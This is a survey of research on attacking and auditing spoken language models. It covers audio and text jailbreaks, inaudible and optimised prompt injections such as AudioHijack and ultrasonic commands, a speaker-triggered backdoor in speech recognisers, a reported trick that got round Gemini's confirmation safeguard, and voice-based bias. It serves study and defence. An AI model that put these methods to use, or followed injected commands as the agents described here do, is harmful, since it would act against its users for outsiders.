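In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) found that four end-to-end models were easier to attack through text than through sound, even though an attacker can adjust sound continuously but can change text only one token at a time. They typed each harmful question and added an optimised string of text, an optimised recording, or both. They optimised the attacks on eight requests and tested them on 480 others.

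The text string alone succeeded 90.9% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 59% on Qwen2.5-Omni. Recordings alone consistently succeeded less often. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the audio encoder dampens the changes made to the recordings. They also kept those changes very quiet and reused one recording for every request. The attacks in the table tailor the sound to each request, so their higher success rates do not contradict this result.

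Attacks that optimised text and sound together succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacks that optimised either one alone. The effect was most striking on Google's Gemma 3N, where the text string alone worked only 3% of the time and recordings alone had little effect, but the two together worked more often. The largest multiples are partly a result of such low starting rates. Even so, a developer who tests typed and spoken attacks separately could overestimate how safe a model is.

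### Both designs under one attack

*'From Prompt to Perturbation'* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared cascades and end-to-end models using an attack that doesn't require access to a model's parameters. Software rewords a harmful request, converts it to speech, adds noise or echo, or changes the speed, and builds on whichever version works best. Over 21 requests, the attack's average success rate was 88.3% on Qwen2-Audio and 83.4% on a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2-7B. On the other four systems, including another cascade, it was between 76.5% and 81.6%.

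Most of this success probably comes from the wording. Changing only the sound succeeded 27% to 41% of the time. Huang and colleagues credit the combination of rewording and sound, because adding noise to the text attack appeared to raise its success on the Whisper cascade from 30.7% to 77.6%. But noise can affect a cascade only by changing the transcript, which is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The 77.6% figure comes from the best round of repeated rewording, and the rewording may account for most of the difference.

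Some other figures are also puzzling. The paper says that cascades take more rounds to break, but SALMONN, an end-to-end model, took as many on average as DuplexCascade, a cascade. For each of the 21 requests, the Whisper cascade took exactly one more round than Qwen2-Audio, and DuplexCascade exactly two more. Such regularity would be very unusual in systems that choose their words partly at random. Until someone repeats the experiment, its results are weak evidence that the two designs are equally vulnerable.

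### Rooms, compression and missing frequencies

An optimised recording can stop working if the sound changes before it reaches the model. Carlini and Wagner's recordings failed when played through a loudspeaker, and a little random noise was enough to disable the basic version. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues hid the changes from human listeners beneath louder sounds, and still made a recogniser write any sentence they chose. They also made changes that survived simulated room acoustics.

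Chen, Song and colleagues optimised their audio with simulated echoes and then played it in a real room. On Qwen-Audio, the strong adversary succeeded with 88% of requests from two metres away. The weak adversary succeeded with 100% or 70%, depending on where the loudspeakers stood. When the optimisation left out the echoes, the weak adversary never succeeded. Across eight models, its success rate fell from 94–100% at one metre to 30–70% at three metres.

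These figures are also oddly regular. For six of the eight models, the success rate for a single try fell by exactly 16 percentage points between one and two metres, and by exactly 24 between two and three. The decline with distance is plausible, but the precise rates need confirmation.

Compressing the audio or adding noise reduced the strong adversary's success rate, but it stayed above 20%. The weak adversary still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Some of its starting sounds worked without any optimisation, so part of its resilience to compression and noise may come from an ordinary spoken instruction.

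Chen, Kim and colleagues tested fragility more directly by removing parts of the added signal while leaving the speech intact. Removing only the highest of eight frequency bands cut the attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 76.7% to 5.4%. An ordinary phone line, which carries little sound above about 3.4 kilohertz, would probably remove that band too. But an attacker who expects a restriction can optimise the signal to work within it. In a small trial with 20 requests, attacks confined to a random selection of about half the signal's time and frequency components succeeded 86% of the time on average.

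### Attacking a model without its parameters

An attacker who lacks a model's parameters can optimise a recording on an open model instead, but the attack often fails to transfer. *GRM* (2026) tested such transfer among four models, and the success rate fell in most cases. Recordings made for Qwen2.5-Omni were a partial exception. They succeeded about 70% of the time on two other models, but the speech in them was also harder to recognise.

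Chen, Song and colleagues describe their attack as generally effective in transfer, with success rates of up to 100% on SALMONN, but the SALMONN rates seem to be based on only three requests. They excluded requests that each model already answered without an attack, and the rates for SALMONN are all multiples of one third. On Qwen2-Audio, where the rates are consistent with all 50 requests remaining, the transfer success rate was at most 4%.

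They also sent recordings optimised on the eight open models to GPT-4o-Audio, a closed model, and none drew a harmful answer. The weak adversary's attack, which aims only for the fixed refusal, succeeded in at least one of ten tries for 13% to 34% of user requests, depending on which open model was used. These recordings contained an audible instruction to give that reply, so the optimised sound may not account for all of the successes. In JALMBench, by contrast, persuasive prompts read aloud drew harmful answers from GPT-4o-Audio for most requests.

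Sometimes an attacker needs only part of a model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) optimised sounds using the encoder without the backbone. For each of three target phrases, such as "Unlock the door", adding one sound to many different recordings made the model produce the phrase between 72.8% and 92.6% of the time on average. The targets were fixed phrases rather than harmful answers. Many developers start from Whisper's encoder, so an attacker may already have something close to the encoder they need, although further training changes it and may weaken the attack.

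Some commercial services also run models that anyone can download, so a company that builds a voice product on such a model cannot assume that attackers lack its parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues took recordings that had worked on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini and sent them to the versions that Microsoft and Mistral host. One attack, which they call auditory blindness, succeeded 88% of the time on the hosted Phi-4-Multimodal and 97% on the hosted Voxtral Mini. Recordings made for Voxtral Mini also succeeded 57% of the time on the larger Voxtral Small, which has the same encoder but a different backbone. These rates overstate the chance that a new recording would succeed, because the recordings tested were already known to work.

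## Prompt injection through sound

In a prompt injection, an outsider reaches the model through something it processes for the user. Outsiders have many chances to do this with voice systems, because a microphone records whoever is nearby and a recording can contain many people's speech.

### Requests and recordings in one stream

The developer of a text agent can mark which words came from the user and which came from an email or a web page. These marks do not reliably stop a language model from following an instruction in the email, but the developer can train the model to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted, and a filter can check that text separately.

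Audio often comes without labels that separate instructions from other content. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that the audio in a voice chat may contain the user's instruction, material for the model to analyse, or both. They describe several ways an outsider's sound can reach the model. A user may upload a video or a recorded call that someone else has altered. A participant in an online meeting may add sound while an assistant takes notes. An agent connected to WhatsApp or Slack may automatically fetch and process a voice message.

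A live microphone adds strangers and loudspeakers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, treat the user's voice as the only trustworthy source in the room and write the signal that reaches the agent as a sum:

$$y(t) = x_{\text{user}}(t) + x_{\text{attacker}}(t)$$

The agent receives only the total, $y(t)$, which is a single number at each moment and does not show how much came from each source.

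### One meeting summary in two designs

Suppose a manager asks her assistant to summarise a recorded meeting. The assistant has tools that read her calendar and send email. A supplier who attended the meeting wants to see her appointments, and added a sound to the recording before sharing it.

In a cascade, the recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, which the developer's software can label and keep apart from the manager's request. If the supplier added a faint spoken instruction, the recogniser may miss it, in which case the attack fails. If the recogniser transcribes it, the backbone may follow it and send the appointments, as it might follow an instruction in an email. But the instruction is then in the transcript, where a filter can catch it before the backbone acts and the manager can find it afterwards.

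In an end-to-end agent, the recording reaches the backbone as audio vectors or tokens. Whoever supplies the recording can still include a spoken instruction, but can also optimise the sound against the model so that it triggers actions without any added words. The model then starts its answer by looking up the calendar and emailing the result. Reviewers could see these actions in a log of tool calls, but would find no sentence in the recording that explains them.

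A cascade loses part of its advantage when it processes live audio. If the manager speaks her request during the meeting, the recogniser puts her words and everyone else's into the same transcript, and the backbone can distinguish them only if another component labels the speakers.

### Hidden commands before language models

Attacks with hidden speech are older than audio language models. DolphinAttack (2017) made voice assistants respond to commands that people could not hear. The attacker multiplies the spoken command $x(t)$ onto a tone of frequency $f$ above the range of human hearing:

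$$s(t) = [1 + m\,x(t)]\cos(2\pi f t)$$

Here $m$ sets how strongly the command changes the tone. A microphone does not respond in exact proportion to the sound that reaches it, and its output includes a small term proportional to $s^2$. Because $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\theta)$, the low-frequency part of $s^2$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + m\,x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2x(t)^2,$$

which contains the original command. The microphone therefore produces an electrical copy of speech that nobody in the room heard. CommanderSong (2018) took another route and hid commands in music, while NUIT (2023) used sounds near the upper limit of hearing.

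These attacks targeted speech recognisers, so the problem began with systems that worked from transcripts. Liu and colleagues explain that older assistants matched the transcript to simple commands, which limited what an attacker could ask for. But an agent built on a language model accepts requests in almost any wording and can combine several tools to carry them out. The earlier attacks were also usually designed for a quiet room in which the user was not speaking.

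Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues applied the idea to multimodal language models in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). According to Chen and colleagues, the attack used altered sounds to make a model write the attacker's instruction into its reply, which then steered the rest of the conversation. The 2023 paper demonstrated this in a few cases on two models, and the alterations were audible.

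### AudioHijack

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack, which extends this approach to work on many models, even when the attacker has never seen the user's request. The altered recording makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen, such as a statement that it will search for something. The model then continues as if the user had asked for the search. Because the instruction first appears in the reply, the attack also works on models that answer questions about speech but do not follow spoken instructions.

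Because a supplier cannot know whether the manager will ask for a summary, a translation or a list of tasks, Chen and colleagues optimised each sound over many requests, as AUDIOJAILBREAK did. They also added a term to the optimisation that penalises the sound when the model pays too little attention to it:

$$L_{\text{att}} = \max(\kappa - W_d,\, 0)$$

Attention weights determine how much each earlier item contributes to the next word. $W_d$ is the average attention weight on the recording across the words of the reply, and $\kappa$ is the level the attacker wants it to reach. On Voxtral Mini, sounds optimised for a single request worked between 18% and 65% of the time after other requests, depending on the target behaviour and on whether the attack used this term. Sounds optimised for many requests had success rates above 77% in every case.

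The team tested 13 end-to-end models and six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing ordinary requests, stating falsehoods, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona and misusing tools. For the first five, they ran 13,000 trials with requests that had not been used in the optimisation, and three language models judged the replies. Average success ranged from 84% to 94%, except on SpeechGPT, where it ranged from 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's tokeniser, which has only 1,000 possible audio tokens and so limits the attacker's options. GLM-4-Voice, which also uses discrete tokens but has a much larger vocabulary, was about as vulnerable as the models with continuous features.

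Only three of the models could use tools. For these, Chen and colleagues multiplied three shares: how often the model called the tool, how often the call had valid syntax, and how often it ran with the right details. The averages over the three models ranged from 79% for reading the calendar and then emailing it to 96% for a web search. These are also the two ends of the range that the paper gives as its overall result. The calendar attack, which is the one in the meeting example, was least successful on Voxtral Mini:

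$$0.63 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.59$$

The low first factor arose because Voxtral Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

Most of the altered recordings lasted 15 seconds, much shorter than a meeting. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3N, the team altered 15 seconds of longer recordings to try to make the model respond that it heard nothing. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one, but rose to 89% when they altered 30 seconds. They did not have the hardware to test longer recordings. An attacker who has the finished recording can optimise the sound to fit it, but someone who plays a sound during a live meeting cannot know what people will say next.

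Chen and colleagues call the injection imperceptible in their paper's title, but they did not test it on listeners. They shaped the changes to resemble room echo and used acoustic measures to judge how noticeable the changes were, comparing each altered recording with an echoing version of the original, not with the clean original. The figures therefore show that the attack sounds much like ordinary echo, but not whether a user who knows the original would notice a difference. A user who had never heard the original would have little reason to be suspicious.

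The team also tested tool misuse and phishing on models hosted by Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. It used its own tool definitions and only recordings that had already worked on its own copies of the models. Tool misuse succeeded 58% of the time on Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Voxtral Mini and 41% on Voxtral Small. Phishing links were harder to transfer to a different backbone because every character has to be correct, and they succeeded 14% of the time on Voxtral Small compared with 52% on Voxtral Mini. AudioHijack needs the parameters of the target model or a close relative, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it transfers poorly between model families. They reported the vulnerability to Microsoft and Mistral AI.

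### Commands played over the user's voice

Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who has no access to the model and can only play a sound while the user is speaking. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, contains 2,160 attack recordings in eight settings, including smart homes, banking and navigation. In each recording, a harmful command overlaps with a harmless request.

The commands were altered in ten ways. Two make the command inaudible by using ultrasound or very high frequencies. Five distort it or turn it into a whisper, so that people hear something like background noise. Three leave it audible but hard to understand, by speeding it up or by using a dialect or a foreign language. The commands also begin with phrases that resemble status messages, so that the agent will treat the command as a new task.

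The researchers gave eleven agents simulated tools and recorded which ones they called. Another language model, Qwen-Max, compared each agent's behaviour with that agent's response to the harmless request alone. On average, the agents followed the injected command 49.4% of the time. The table gives results for five of the agents, in percent.

| Agent | Followed the injected command | Completed the user's request, no attack | Completed the user's request, under attack |
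|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1 | 93.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 49.6 | 83.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1 | 93.5 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0 | 42.0 | 10.1 |

Liu and colleagues describe a "capability paradox", in which better agents are easier to hijack because they understand more of what they receive. Across all eleven agents, attack success and the ability to complete ordinary requests correlate at about 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed few injected commands, but it also failed at most ordinary requests. The link is not fixed, since Qwen3-Omni-Flash was slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro at ordinary requests and followed far fewer injected commands. Similarly, some early models resisted spoken jailbreaks mainly because they understood speech poorly.

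Success depended more on how the command was altered than on the choice of agent. The ultrasonic method succeeded 81.6% of the time on average and foreign speech 72.4%, but whispered commands only 5.8%. Among different wordings, commands that began by announcing the end of the previous task worked 60.8% of the time, compared with 19.7% for those that began by imitating the model's own reasoning.

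An injected command can work even while the user is speaking. When it overlapped more of the user's speech, its success rate stayed level or rose, but the agents completed fewer of the user's own requests, often under 20% when the overlap was more than 75%. This makes the attack easier to notice, because users don't get what they asked for.

The team also tried the attacks in real rooms. At half a metre, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it stood at a right angle. At two to five metres, they report that a foreign-language command worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance, but these are single cases, so they don't establish a reliable success rate.

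Twenty volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, aged 20 to 40, then each completed 30 trials using a Doubao AI Smartphone while the team played hidden commands. They rarely noticed the inaudible commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of those. They often noticed the distorted commands. When the commands were in dialect or a foreign language, they tended to hear a voice without understanding it, so the attack may still pass unnoticed in a café. The team needed a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker to play the inaudible commands, so a passer-by with only a phone could not easily do the same.

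In one demonstration, a user asked the phone about the weather and a travel route, and a hidden command made it text the attacker a link to the user's location. The paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another, which matters because background noise affects both the attack and the chance that someone hears it.

Liu and colleagues warn that the tool calls recorded in their sandbox do not prove that every real deployment would carry out the same high-risk action. A bank's app, for example, may require a fingerprint before a transfer. The phone demonstration shows that at least one commercial product could act on a hidden command, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen.

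### How much comes from the end-to-end design?

All 13 models in AudioHijack and all 11 agents in *Piggybacking on Perception* take in sound directly. The results show that end-to-end systems are vulnerable, but neither study tested a cascaded system, so they don't show whether end-to-end systems are more vulnerable than the ones they replaced.

AudioHijack depends more clearly on the end-to-end design, because the transcript in a cascaded system would block the calculation it uses to adjust the waveform. An attacker could still optimise a sound so that the speech recogniser transcribes it as an instruction, but a text filter could then check that instruction.

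The attacks that overlap with the user's speech probably depend less on the end-to-end design. An encoder that takes 16,000 samples a second cannot represent frequencies above 8 kilohertz, so an ultrasonic command can reach the model only after a microphone, or a simulation of one, has turned it back into ordinary speech. A recogniser in a cascaded system would receive the same speech. The strong effect of the opening phrase also suggests that the words matter, and a transcript would preserve them. The defence that Liu and colleagues propose separates the command from the user's voice and transcribes it before blocking it. It detected several kinds of attack more than 80% of the time, so a recogniser could evidently extract some words from them.

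Without such separation, a recogniser might transcribe only the louder voice, which would protect the user by accident. Cascades did better in Billa's noise test, but this is only indirect support because the background chatter contained no commands. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the right comparison, testing a system of speech separation, Whisper and GPT-4o alongside end-to-end models on recordings with several speakers. But it examines bystanders' privacy, not whether a system follows their instructions.

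The most useful evidence favours end-to-end models. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave models the same injected instructions as text and as synthetic speech, while keeping the user's request in writing. Attack success fell from 27.3% with text to 1.3% with speech on GPT-Audio mini, and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. Supplying the text is roughly what a cascade with a perfect speech recogniser would do, so this is close to comparing cascaded and end-to-end systems with the same backbone.

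Zhang, Baroian and colleagues suggest that models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples, and to treat sounds and images as material to describe. They tested this idea most thoroughly with images. When given only one instruction, six models followed it almost every time, whether it came as text or as a picture of text. When two instructions conflicted, the models followed the one given as text 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the picture.

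This protection may not last in a voice assistant. If the manager speaks her request, the model has to follow speech, and the supplier's instruction arrives in the same form as hers. Training could also remove the protection. When the researchers trained a model on harmless instructions shown as images, it became more likely to follow injected instructions in images. Training a model to follow spoken requests may have the same effect with sound. The audio experiment used ordinary synthetic speech, so its result does not apply to AudioHijack, which can work without the model treating the recording as an instruction.

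The evidence suggests that the better design depends on the attacker. A cascade offers more protection against someone who can use the model's parameters to optimise a sound. An end-to-end model may be safer against someone who only speaks an instruction into a recording, provided that the user types the request.

### A recogniser trained to mishear one person

A transcript protects the user only if the recogniser is trustworthy. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) showed how someone could modify a recogniser so that it transcribes most people normally but changes the words of one chosen speaker. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model and that a particular input triggers. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) had already used environmental sounds to trigger a backdoor in Whisper. In the newer attack, the target's ordinary voice triggers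 the backdoor, so the attacker does not need to be present or alter any recording.

The attacker does need to modify the recogniser before the victim starts using it, perhaps as an insider or as the supplier of a customised version. The training has two phases. In the first, the recogniser learns to identify speakers while it continues to learn transcription:

$$L = L_{\text{transcription}} + \lambda L_{\text{speaker}}$$

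Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. In the second phase, the attacker pairs the target's speech with false transcripts and other people's speech with correct ones. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech. They tested the result on real recordings from other sessions.

The simplest version replaced everything Dench said with a fixed phrase. It worked on 90.2% of clips with a medium-sized Whisper model and 97.0% with Parakeet, a recogniser from NVIDIA. In the main test, the false phrase appeared for at most 1.7% of clips from other speakers. With four other actors as targets, the success rate on Whisper fell to between 50% and 68%, and voices similar to the target's sometimes triggered the backdoor.

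Another version added an order for a bank transfer to the end of the transcript, which was then passed to an agent with simulated banking tools. Whisper inserted the order into 93.2% of Dench's clips. When it did, the rate at which agents made the transfer ranged from 47.9% for Claude Haiku to 82.3% for Claude Opus. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 45% to 77%. The abstract reports somewhat higher figures, 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for the transfer. GPT-4o's result of 57.3% varied so much between three training runs that it is weak evidence about that agent.

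In the meeting example, the order would appear in the transcript as the manager's words. She might spot a payment she never mentioned, but a filter that looks for suspicious instructions from outsiders would have no basis for flagging it. A subtler version of the attack adds or removes a "not". It worked on only 35% of suitable clips and made the recogniser noticeably worse for everyone. But each altered sentence still reads naturally, so someone would have to compare the transcript with the recording to detect the change.

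He and colleagues argued that sound can do no more to a cascade than hostile text can. The backdoor is consistent with this because the backbone still receives only text, although that text now depends on who is speaking. A simple classifier using the final layer of Whisper's encoder could distinguish Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy, so removing the speaker's identity from the transcript does not remove it from the system.

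End-to-end models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni produced the fixed phrase for 92.4% of Dench's clips, but also for 19.5% of other people's speech in one set of ordinary recordings. Further training on clean data almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, but training the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni on one such dataset only reduced the attack's average success rate from 46.5% to 32.5%. A compromised recogniser is thus a serious risk for cascades, but replacing the cascade with an end-to-end model would not remove the risk of a backdoor.

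### A question that the user never heard

Some attacks on voice assistants arrive as text rather than sound. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes how the company's researchers attacked the voice assistant Gemini through phone notifications. An attacker sends the victim a message containing instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or another app. When the victim asks Gemini to read out new notifications, those instructions enter the conversation.

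Google had already blocked a simpler version in which the message told Gemini to act when the user next said something like "yes". The SafeBreach researchers inferred that a safeguard checked whether the user's "yes" answered a question Gemini had just asked, so they made Gemini ask permission for the harmful action where the user would not hear it. Gemini did not read certain links aloud, so the question could appear on the screen while Gemini asked something harmless aloud. A driver who answered "yes" to the spoken question would also approve the written one. In another method, Gemini asked the hidden question in a language the user did not understand.

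In demonstrations, the attack opened a smart window, stored false information in Gemini's long-term memory and set up a daily task that read the user's messages. With a related technique, the researchers made a phone join a video call and transmit from its camera. They reported the attacks to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved content classifier had stopped them. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attacks in practice.

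The flaw was in the text-to-speech step, which cascades also have. The safeguard checked everything Gemini wrote, but the user heard only part of it. A model that generates speech directly avoids this gap, but the system around it may still keep a written record, as GPT-Live does. Developers who base a safeguard on such a record have to make sure the record matches what the user heard.

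## Inferring traits from a voice and imitating it

An end-to-end model can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. Its backbone receives the speaker's voice along with the words, so it may infer the speaker's identity or traits and answer differently. Luo and colleagues note that it may also reveal information about people talking in the background, who never chose to use the model. A model that generates speech directly might also reproduce someone's voice.

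He et al. (2024) raised the first of these worries but did not test it. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi et al., 2025) reports three experiments on GPT-4o, repeated on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-Audio. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse many requests of this kind. According to *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), these include requests to identify a speaker or guess a speaker's race, occupation, religion, personality or politics.

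### Naming the speaker

The first experiment used recordings of 12 public figures, including Donald Trump, the singer Billie Eilish and the poet Ocean Vuong. The clips lasted 5, 10 or 15 seconds and came from YouTube videos published after GPT-4o's training data ended. The researchers started with 150 clips of each person and removed any whose speaker GPT-4o could identify from the transcript alone. An earlier version of the paper, *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), reports that this left between 31 clips (Trump) and 145 (the comedian Nikki Glaser). The researchers then asked about each clip in five different ways and took the most common answer.

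GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the time, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it named Trump correctly every time (based on about 26 clips), Kamala Harris 72.1% of the time and Vuong 11.5%. Its accuracy averaged 51% across the 12 people, compared with 24% for Gemini and 4% for Qwen2-Audio, which often gave no name.

The filtering did not remove every clue in the words. A few sentences about mathematics may not be enough to identify the YouTuber Grant Sanderson, but they narrow the possibilities, and a male American voice narrows them further. The experiment therefore shows that sound helped GPT-4o name people, but not that it recognised each person from the voice alone. A model can also name only people whose names and voices it could connect in training, which protects most private individuals. It might still recognise that two recordings came from the same private person,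 but the experiment did not test this.

GPT-4o's refusals depended on how He and colleagues asked the question. It refused for all 43 synthetic voices when asked directly whether the speaker was male or female, but answered correctly more than 90% of the time when the question was part of an invented decision that depended on gender. Direct questions about ethnicity also always failed. In invented decisions, GPT-4o refused between 23% and 57% of the time, depending on the group. When it did answer, it was right about 91% of Black speakers but never about Native American, Pacific Islander or Middle Eastern speakers. These figures are rough because each group had only ten clips, but they show that a model may misidentify a speaker's ethnicity as well as reveal it.

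### Promotion advice for identical sentences

In the second experiment, He and colleagues asked each model whether to promote a construction worker based on a recording of the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker", spoken in one of 20 male or 23 female synthetic voices. They repeated this for a makeup salesperson. The table shows the percentage of male and female voices that each model recommended for promotion.

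| Model | Construction worker, male | Construction worker, female | Makeup salesperson, male | Makeup salesperson, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 34.8 | 45.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0 | 47.8 | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 45.0 | 65.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4o's figures for the construction worker amount to 13 of 20 male voices and 8 of 23 female voices. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this unusual would arise about 7% of the time if the voice's gender had no effect. The gap for the makeup salesperson is even weaker evidence, and the other two models mostly treated female voices the same as male voices or better.

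Other versions of the task showed less bias. When He and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a speaker should apply to be a carpenter or a housekeeper, it recommended carpentry for 75.0% of male voices and 69.6% of female ones. When asked whether a student sounded confident, it answered yes for all 43 voices. But when they instructed it to offer men a higher salary than women, it followed the instruction for 42 of the 43 voices. An employer could therefore have used it to discriminate without asking applicants their gender.

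The experiment is better evidence that the voice affects decisions than that GPT-4o consistently favours men. Every voice spoke the same sentence and the models always gave their most likely answer, so a cascade with an accurate recogniser would have given every voice the same advice.

### Emotion at work

The third experiment used 174 recordings of eight actors speaking neutral sentences in happy or angry voices. He and colleagues instructed the models to refuse any request to infer emotions in a workplace or school, then asked them for the emotion of a client talking to a paralegal and pressed them to ignore restrictions. GPT-4o refused for 43.1% of the recordings but always refused when given only transcripts. Gemini and Qwen2-Audio never refused when given the recordings.

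The researchers conclude that hearing the emotion led GPT-4o to disregard an instruction that it followed when given text. But GPT-4o may also have refused the transcripts because a neutral written sentence contains no evidence of emotion. In a second scenario, about a secretary's recording from a meeting, GPT-4o refused 86.8% of the time, so the refusal rate depends heavily on the wording.

When GPT-4o did answer in the first scenario, it correctly identified 84.6% of the happy recordings and 48.3% of the angry ones. Guessing between the two options would get about half right. Gemini favoured "happy" even more, identifying 93.1% of the happy recordings and 27.6% of the angry ones, while Qwen2-Audio favoured "angry", with 55.2% and 96.6%. High accuracy on one emotion therefore partly reflects which answer a model tends to give.

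### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) announced GPT-Realtime-2, a newer voice model for developers. Nobody seems to have repeated the three Princeton experiments exactly on such models, but several studies have tested the same abilities.

Many models still identify speakers' traits when asked. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, with labels taken from speakers' biographies and public records. Nine models it classes as open identified gender 92.9% of the time on average and almost never refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93.9% of the time, while GPT-4o-Audio refused 63.4% of questions about gender and every question about weight.

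The benchmark's results on social traits are harder to interpret. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was right about education 58.3% of the time, but no other model reached 21%, so it may simply have favoured a common answer. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on transcripts alone, to show that the information came from the voice. Accuracy fell below random guessing, which suggests the models often declined to guess without audio. That makes the comparison a poor measure of how much the voice adds.

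Models can recognise a trait in a voice without acting on it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5 Omni models. When each model played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but said that nothing was wrong, all four ended the call as routine in all five runs. In the other scenarios, they approved a bank transfer that a frightened customer had authorised, with one exception in 20 runs, and enrolled a volunteer who had agreed sarcastically. Yet when asked directly how the speaker sounded, three of the four usually recognised the distress, fear or sarcasm.

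These models were also poor at recognising accents when the words suggested a different country. GPT-Realtime-2 named the right accent in at most 1 of 15 runs for each of five synthetic voices, and it usually named the country the speaker was describing. Bartelds and colleagues wrote the passages to mislead, so the models might do better in ordinary conversation. Still, the results suggest that some guesses about a speaker come from the words, and a cascaded system could make those guesses too.

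Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, looked for bias in open-ended answers. They gave 12 models recordings of 91 actors reading the same sentences, then asked for hobbies that the speaker might enjoy, a short story, or an assessment of the speaker as a job candidate, among other tasks. Their measure for gender amounts to

$$100 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|P_{\text{women}}(v)-P_{\text{men}}(v)\right|,$$

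where $P(v)$ is the share of answers for each group that contain the value $v$, such as "yoga". A score of 0 means that men and women get the same mix of answers, and 100 means that the two sets have nothing in common.

The average score was 14.0 for hobbies and 12.1 for stories, but only 1.9 for job candidates. One model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, scored 46 for hobbies, suggesting yoga and baking more often to women and martial arts and hiking more often to men. A score of 46 means that 54% of the two groups' answers overlap, although Lin and colleagues write that they barely do. The job task is the closest to the promotion experiment, and its low average suggests that bias in hiring advice is usually small, but five of the 12 models still showed a statistically significant difference between men and women on this task. The newest commercial model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

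A model can also give some speakers worse answers without stereotyping them. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with identical questions spoken in six English accents. An automated grader found no significant overall difference in helpfulness, but 18 human raters judged the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than those to American ones. Women with Eastern European accents got the lowest automated scores. Each combination of accent and gender was based on one speaker's voice, so the study cannot separate the effect of an accent from that of the particular speaker. Of the 879 poorly rated answers, only four came from Qwen3-Omni, and the rest came from the two weaker models.

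In the same study, the three models named the right accent only 19.4% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, but the quality of their answers still varied with accent. Testing only whether a model can name an accent, or whether it refuses to, would have missed this bias.

Newer commercial models have smaller gaps of this kind. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), GPT-Realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for those with a Mandarin accent. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the figures were 94.6% and 89.8%.

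### Unequal treatment in a cascade

A cascade does not guarantee equal treatment either. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) cites earlier research that found speech recognisers made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Even if the language model in a cascade does not receive a speaker's accent, it still receives the transcription errors that the accent causes.

Tam and Chen's own experiment shows how much such mistakes can matter. They gave six models 170 patient descriptions and asked whether each patient needed surgery. The models received each description as the original text, synthetic speech, or a transcript of that speech. The table gives the percentage of cases in which four of the models recommended surgery.

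| Model | Original text | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 19.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 21.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 97.6 | 14.8 | 75.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 53.9 | 26.5 | 88.8 |

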